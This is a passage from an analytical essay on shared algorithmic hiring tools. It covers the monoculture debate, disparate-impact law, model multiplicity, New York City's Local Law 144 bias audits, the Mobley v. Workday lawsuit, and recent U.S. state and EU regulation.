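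The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling is that a shared tool explores less if it always recommends whoever looks best on present evidence. Suppose the first few people with career gaps whom it recommends turn out badly, by bad luck. It then stops recommending people with gaps, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. If five employers learn separately and each has a 20% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all five make it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, for a choice between two options and given enough time, separate learners who never deliberately experiment are less likely than a shared one to leave society wrong about which option is better.

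Hiring differs from that set-up because two firms can't hire the same person. Even if all firms agree on the ranking, most have to go further down the list and try candidates they would otherwise ignore. To see whether this solves the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market of 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Each candidate had a fixed but unknown chance of performing well. Firms started with five observations of each candidate, the same five for all firms under monoculture and a different five for each firm otherwise. In every round, the firms took turns hiring whoever looked best to them, and all firms saw how every hire performed.

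The separate firms' hires were still closer to the best possible, and at the end an observer with all the information would have misjudged fewer candidates. Both results held for every number of firms tested. A pooled tool that began with all the firms' observations made much better hires than the separate firms and left the observer about equally well informed.

Ten separate firms start with 50 observations of each candidate between them, while the ordinary shared tool starts with five, so some of the separate firms' lead must come from knowing more at the outset. The simulation also lets every firm see how its competitors' hires turned out. Real employers don't share that information, so separate firms would learn more slowly in practice.

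Hedden and Raghavan note that large online platforms already experiment, and that a little variety among users can produce enough exploration without anyone planning it. A shared tool with an exploration bonus could solve the problem directly, and its vendor could spread the cost over many clients. But each client would have the same reason as a single firm to avoid the extra interviews. Unless a vendor deliberately explores, sharing probably does reduce learning about atypical candidates, because every tool starts with the least evidence about them.

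### If the number of jobs can change

The reply about exclusion depends on the number of jobs being fixed, but some employers hire everyone who meets a certain standard, as the recruitment firm in the Philippines did. Suppose three such employers each accept 60% of applicants. If they share a tool, 40% of applicants get no offer, compared with 6.4% (0.4³) if they judge independently. Hedden and Raghavan agree that separate tools get more people hired when employers use a fixed standard, but reply that this assumes more jobs. That is right for an economy with far more applicants than vacancies. But where employers leave jobs open because too few applicants pass their filters, the jobs already exist, and separate tools could help fill some of them.

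Shared screening could also leave vacancies open for longer, as Hedden and Raghavan mention, because firms would pursue the same few people and have to start again when those people went elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many jobs this affects. Treating the number of jobs as fixed is probably a good approximation for the whole market in a slump, but a poor one for an occupation with a staff shortage.

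### If a person's attention matters in itself

The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to interviews, because an applicant can hold only one full-time job but attend many interviews. Suppose three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 people. With a shared tool, 25 people get three interviews each. If the employers choose independently, about 58 people get at least one.

Hedden and Raghavan compare screening to a sports league, where a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, and that human consideration might be good in itself, which would be a reason to spread it more evenly. But they think consideration usually brings little benefit to a person who doesn't get the job.

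This underrates interviews, which can change who gets the job. In an interview, the claims clerk could explain the eight months. Hedden and Raghavan leave interviews out because they study a market in which algorithms make the whole decision. They reason that if this extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. That inference is doubtful, because in the milder cases a later stage can correct the tool's mistakes, but only for people the tool has let through. When employers share a tool, nobody corrects its mistakes about the people it rejects.

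### If rejection makes the next job harder to get

Two hiring systems can leave the same number of people out of work each year but spread that unemployment very differently. Suppose three people compete for two one-year jobs, three years in a row. If they take turns, each is out of work for one year. If the same person always loses, that person is out of work for all three. The long spell does more lasting damage because callbacks fall as unemployment lengthens, and a tool that penalises gaps in employment would add to that damage.

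That supports the critics only if shared tools make long spells more common, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that good separate tools might do the same. In Peng and Garg's result, a market with many separate judgments almost always hires the ablest people, so it also almost always rejects the least able, every year. The strongest economic argument against monoculture is therefore a problem for Creel and Hellman. Separate judgments protect able people from repeated mistakes, but only a lottery or more jobs would help people whom employers correctly judge to be weaker.

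It is hard to find a direct answer from the critics to the argument about fixed jobs. The closest is the pymetrics study of May 2026, in which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues argue that employment depends on the cumulative decisions of many employers, so monoculture may shut some applicants out of the labour market. Their records show repeated rejection at the screening stage but not who eventually found work.

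Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of what happens when a market moves towards or away from a shared tool. Linking a vendor's records to applicants' later employment would be a good start. If people whom the tool rejected everywhere found work as quickly as similar people who had narrowly passed, the repeated rejections would have done them little harm. If they stayed out of work longer, researchers would still need to know whether other people had been hired instead.

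## What audits and discrimination law can detect

Discrimination law compares groups of applicants, not individuals' chances across employers, so employers who share a screening tool can all reject the same people without breaking the law. In the United States, a rejected applicant can claim that an employer intentionally discriminated, or that a neutral-looking practice unjustifiably disadvantaged a protected group, such as women, Black people or people over 40. The second claim, called disparate impact, suits software better because a model can do this without anyone intending it.

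### Disparate impact step by step

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an insurer to be claims clerks, and its system removes anyone with a career gap longer than six months. More of the women have taken time off to care for relatives, so the rule removes 30% of them and 10% of the men.

The applicants first have to show a significant gap between groups, identify the practice behind it, and show that the practice caused it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed these elements in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an early ruling in a lawsuit against the software company Workday. Here, 70% of women and 90% of men pass, an impact ratio of 0.78, and the significance test gives about 11, so the applicants can easily show a significant gap.

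The insurer can then defend the rule as a business necessity. It might have records showing that clerks who return from long gaps take longer to train.

Even if the court accepts that defence, the applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) defines this as a process that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact. The applicants might show that a short test of claims handling picks equally good clerks and passes 85% of men and 80% of women, so that the women's pass rate is 0.94 times the men's. The court could then hold the insurer liable and make it switch to the test.

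Applicants can often think of an alternative to a fixed rule themselves. A trained model is harder to challenge because the obvious alternative is another model, which they have neither the data nor the money to build.

### Equally accurate models that pass different people

Such alternatives often exist. Suppose the insurer tests two models on 100 people whose ability it knows, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Half of each group would make good clerks. Each model passes 50 people and makes 20 mistakes.

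| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates wrongly rejected | 10 from B | 5 from each group |
| Weak candidates wrongly passed | 10 from A | 5 from each group |
| People judged correctly | 80% | 80% |
| Passed from group A | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Passed from group B | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Impact ratio for group B | 0.43 | 1.00 |

A model's accuracy limits how many mistakes it makes, but not which people they affect. If each model made only four mistakes, even the one that most favored A would pass 27 people from A and 23 from B, a ratio of 0.85. Searching for a fairer model can therefore help most where predictions are poor. Hiring seems to be such a case. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary model, and only about a third of the people it chose would have been hired after an interview.

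Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models make different predictions about particular people, from procedural multiplicity, in which they reach their predictions in different ways but may still make the same ones. Only predictive multiplicity can change who gets an interview.

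According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Black and colleagues and several other groups argued in 2024 that firms making high-stakes decisions should search for less discriminatory algorithms on their own initiative. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a stronger argument, that business necessity makes no sense as a defence of one model when others predict equally well. That goes slightly too far, because an employer may need a model of some kind, but it would struggle to explain why it needed a particular model once it knew of another that predicted equally well.

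*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* gives a procedure by which a firm can show that it has searched enough, which addresses sceptics' objection that the search would never end because the next model might always be fairer. A much simpler calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose the insurer trains 59 equally accurate models, varying the random choices in training, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. If at least 5% of all the models it could have trained this way had a smaller gap, the chance that none of the 59 was among them would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The insurer can therefore be reasonably confident that training more models the same way would seldom help. This conclusion doesn't extend to models trained on different features or a different definition of success.

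The comparison also requires good data. If the test data include few members of group B, the model that looks fairest out of 59 may do so by chance, and its advantage could disappear with new applicants. Pymetrics adjusted its models for group gaps before using them, but some positions still had large gaps. The models' accuracy is also uncertain because employers seldom know how rejected applicants would have performed.

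The alternative must also serve the employer equally well. The exploring model that Li and colleagues tested chose a more diverse group than the ordinary model but produced fewer hires per interview. An employer could use that difference to defend the ordinary model, but would have a harder time defending its recruiters, who produced far fewer hires per interview than either model.

### New York City's bias audits

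Disparate-impact cases usually begin after the harm, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a check in advance. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

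According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the auditor computes each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the sample's median if the tool gives scores. From these rates, the auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

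The median can be a poor guide to what happens at a strict cutoff. In the earlier example of a familiar and an unfamiliar group with the same abilities, half of each group's best estimates are above the median, so an auditor using the median would report a ratio of 1.00. At the employer's cutoff, the ratio was 0.27.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Readers usually can't tell. Pooling can hide large gaps at particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics records. Gerchick and colleagues think the audit reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for HireVue tools probably share results from the same analyses.

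Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. In some cases the test data were randomly generated scores, so they can't be used to learn anything about the tool.

Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study *Null Compliance* (2024), which, as Gerchick and colleagues report, found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The 13 audit reports in that study contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so the remaining 4% averages about one low ratio per report.

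Missing data make even these ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group as

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

where x is the number of people whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be in group B and 50% of the most successful group, so the published ratio is 0.90. If there are another 50 applicants of unknown group, B's true rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, which puts the ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. The method is extreme, because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When the researchers spread them in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

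Few employers publish an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, but this doesn't prove that the other 98% broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at scores alongside CVs can conclude that it is exempt. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem, because a missing audit may mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply to it.

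In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper, 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Those companies had at least published something, so the comparison probably understates how common problems are among employers in general.

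The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits.) Relying on complaints is a weak strategy because applicants can't easily see which tool scored them.

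Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning concerns the department's work in general, not Local Law 144 specifically. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

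### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American lawsuit on automated screening, Derek Mobley is suing a software vendor, Workday, rather than an employer. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. He also alleges that the tools used pymetrics.

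In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead. Anti-discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate rejecting or advancing candidates to it. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age isn't liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it doesn't find workers for employers, and the claims of intentional discrimination, because being aware of an unequal effect isn't the same as intending it.

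At this stage, a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claim is plausible. Lin treated one man's 100 rejections by many employers as comparable to one employer's rejection of 100 similar applicants, and took them as a sign that something common to the tools might be responsible. She therefore gave repeated rejection legal weight only as evidence of bias against a group.

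That evidence is modest on its own. If employers interview four to six of every 250 applicants, a typical applicant who applies for 100 jobs has a 9 to 20% chance of getting no interviews, assuming the outcomes are independent. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a knock-out question set by the employer could also produce one, and Workday wouldn't be liable for applying an employer's own rule.

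In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". This covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The order only let the plaintiffs notify others who could join the claim, and made no finding on whether the tools discriminate.

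Workday had argued that its tools affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin answered that a common policy can have a provable overall effect even if some units show none. That reasoning helps the plaintiffs bring a single case, but it could also weaken their statistical evidence, because a nationwide average can hide disparities at individual employers, as a pooled audit can.

Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, and not only employees, can claim disparate impact under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have ruled that applicants cannot. Lin ruled that they can, and confirmed it in March 2026, according to HR Dive. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the March order changed little. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends,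 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's next attempt to narrow the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Claims under California's employment law can go ahead even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

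She also allowed a disability claim that bears on career gaps. HR Dive reports that the plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that Workday's tools screened her out because of medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. If the plaintiff can prove this, a gap in a CV could legally count as a proxy for illness, though that theory would not cover a parent's eight months of childcare.

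The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of much larger groups. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported their request in September, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's answer of 10 November. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages.

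Workday also notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so a few people's experiences would look much the same whether or not the tools were biased. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced when a feature was on and when it was off. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments.

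### Federal, state and European rules in December 2026

In 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance the agency relied on, about adverse impact from hiring software, was later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September 2025, the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints.

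Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, and Lin's 2026 rulings came after the order. But they now have to sue without the agency's power to demand an employer's records, which makes it harder to show a gap and harder still to find a better model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* notes that by late 2024 several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Such pressure is now more likely to come from the states.

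Illinois amendments in force since 1 January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice that they use it, according to National Law Review (2026). California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the demands on employers there as increasingly complex.

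Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in hiring and other important decisions. Its legislature later delayed the start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate changes.

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. The software's makers must check their data for bias, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and employers must monitor how the software works. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. If the postponement became law, employers and vendors don't have to comply yet. Both the Colorado and EU timetables have been unstable, so readers may want to check the current dates.

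### Applicants nobody counts

American discrimination law and New York's audits cover different groups, and neither covers everyone whom screening can exclude.

| Who loses out | Does a New York audit count them? | Can they claim disparate impact under federal law? |
|---|---|---|
| Women, or Black applicants | Yes | Yes |
| People over 40 | No | Yes in Lin's court, no in some others |
| Disabled people | No | Yes |
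| People with career gaps | No | Only if the rule hits a protected group harder |
| People rejected everywhere | No | No, though repeated rejection can be evidence of group bias |

In the example at the start of this section, if the claims clerk is a woman, she could challenge the gap rule because it removed more women than men. A man with the same eight months off for the same reason couldn't bring that claim, but he would benefit if she won and the insurer dropped the rule.

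If gaps were equally common among men and women, neither group could win this way. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, 50 of each have a gap, and the system removes all 100. If the insurer then passes 40% of the remaining applicants of each sex, 180 men and 180 women get through. The impact ratio between men and women is 1.00, although no one with a gap gets through.

People rejected by every employer go undetected for a different reason. An impact ratio measures a tool's effect on groups, and it stays the same whether the people who fail at one employer pass or fail at the next.

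Local Law 144 does not require the calculations that would find either kind of applicant, although they are no harder than those auditors already do. An employer could calculate selection rates for people with employment gaps, without degrees or from other occupations, using fields its applicant-tracking system already stores. A vendor with many clients could report how many people had applied to five or more employers and received no recommendation.
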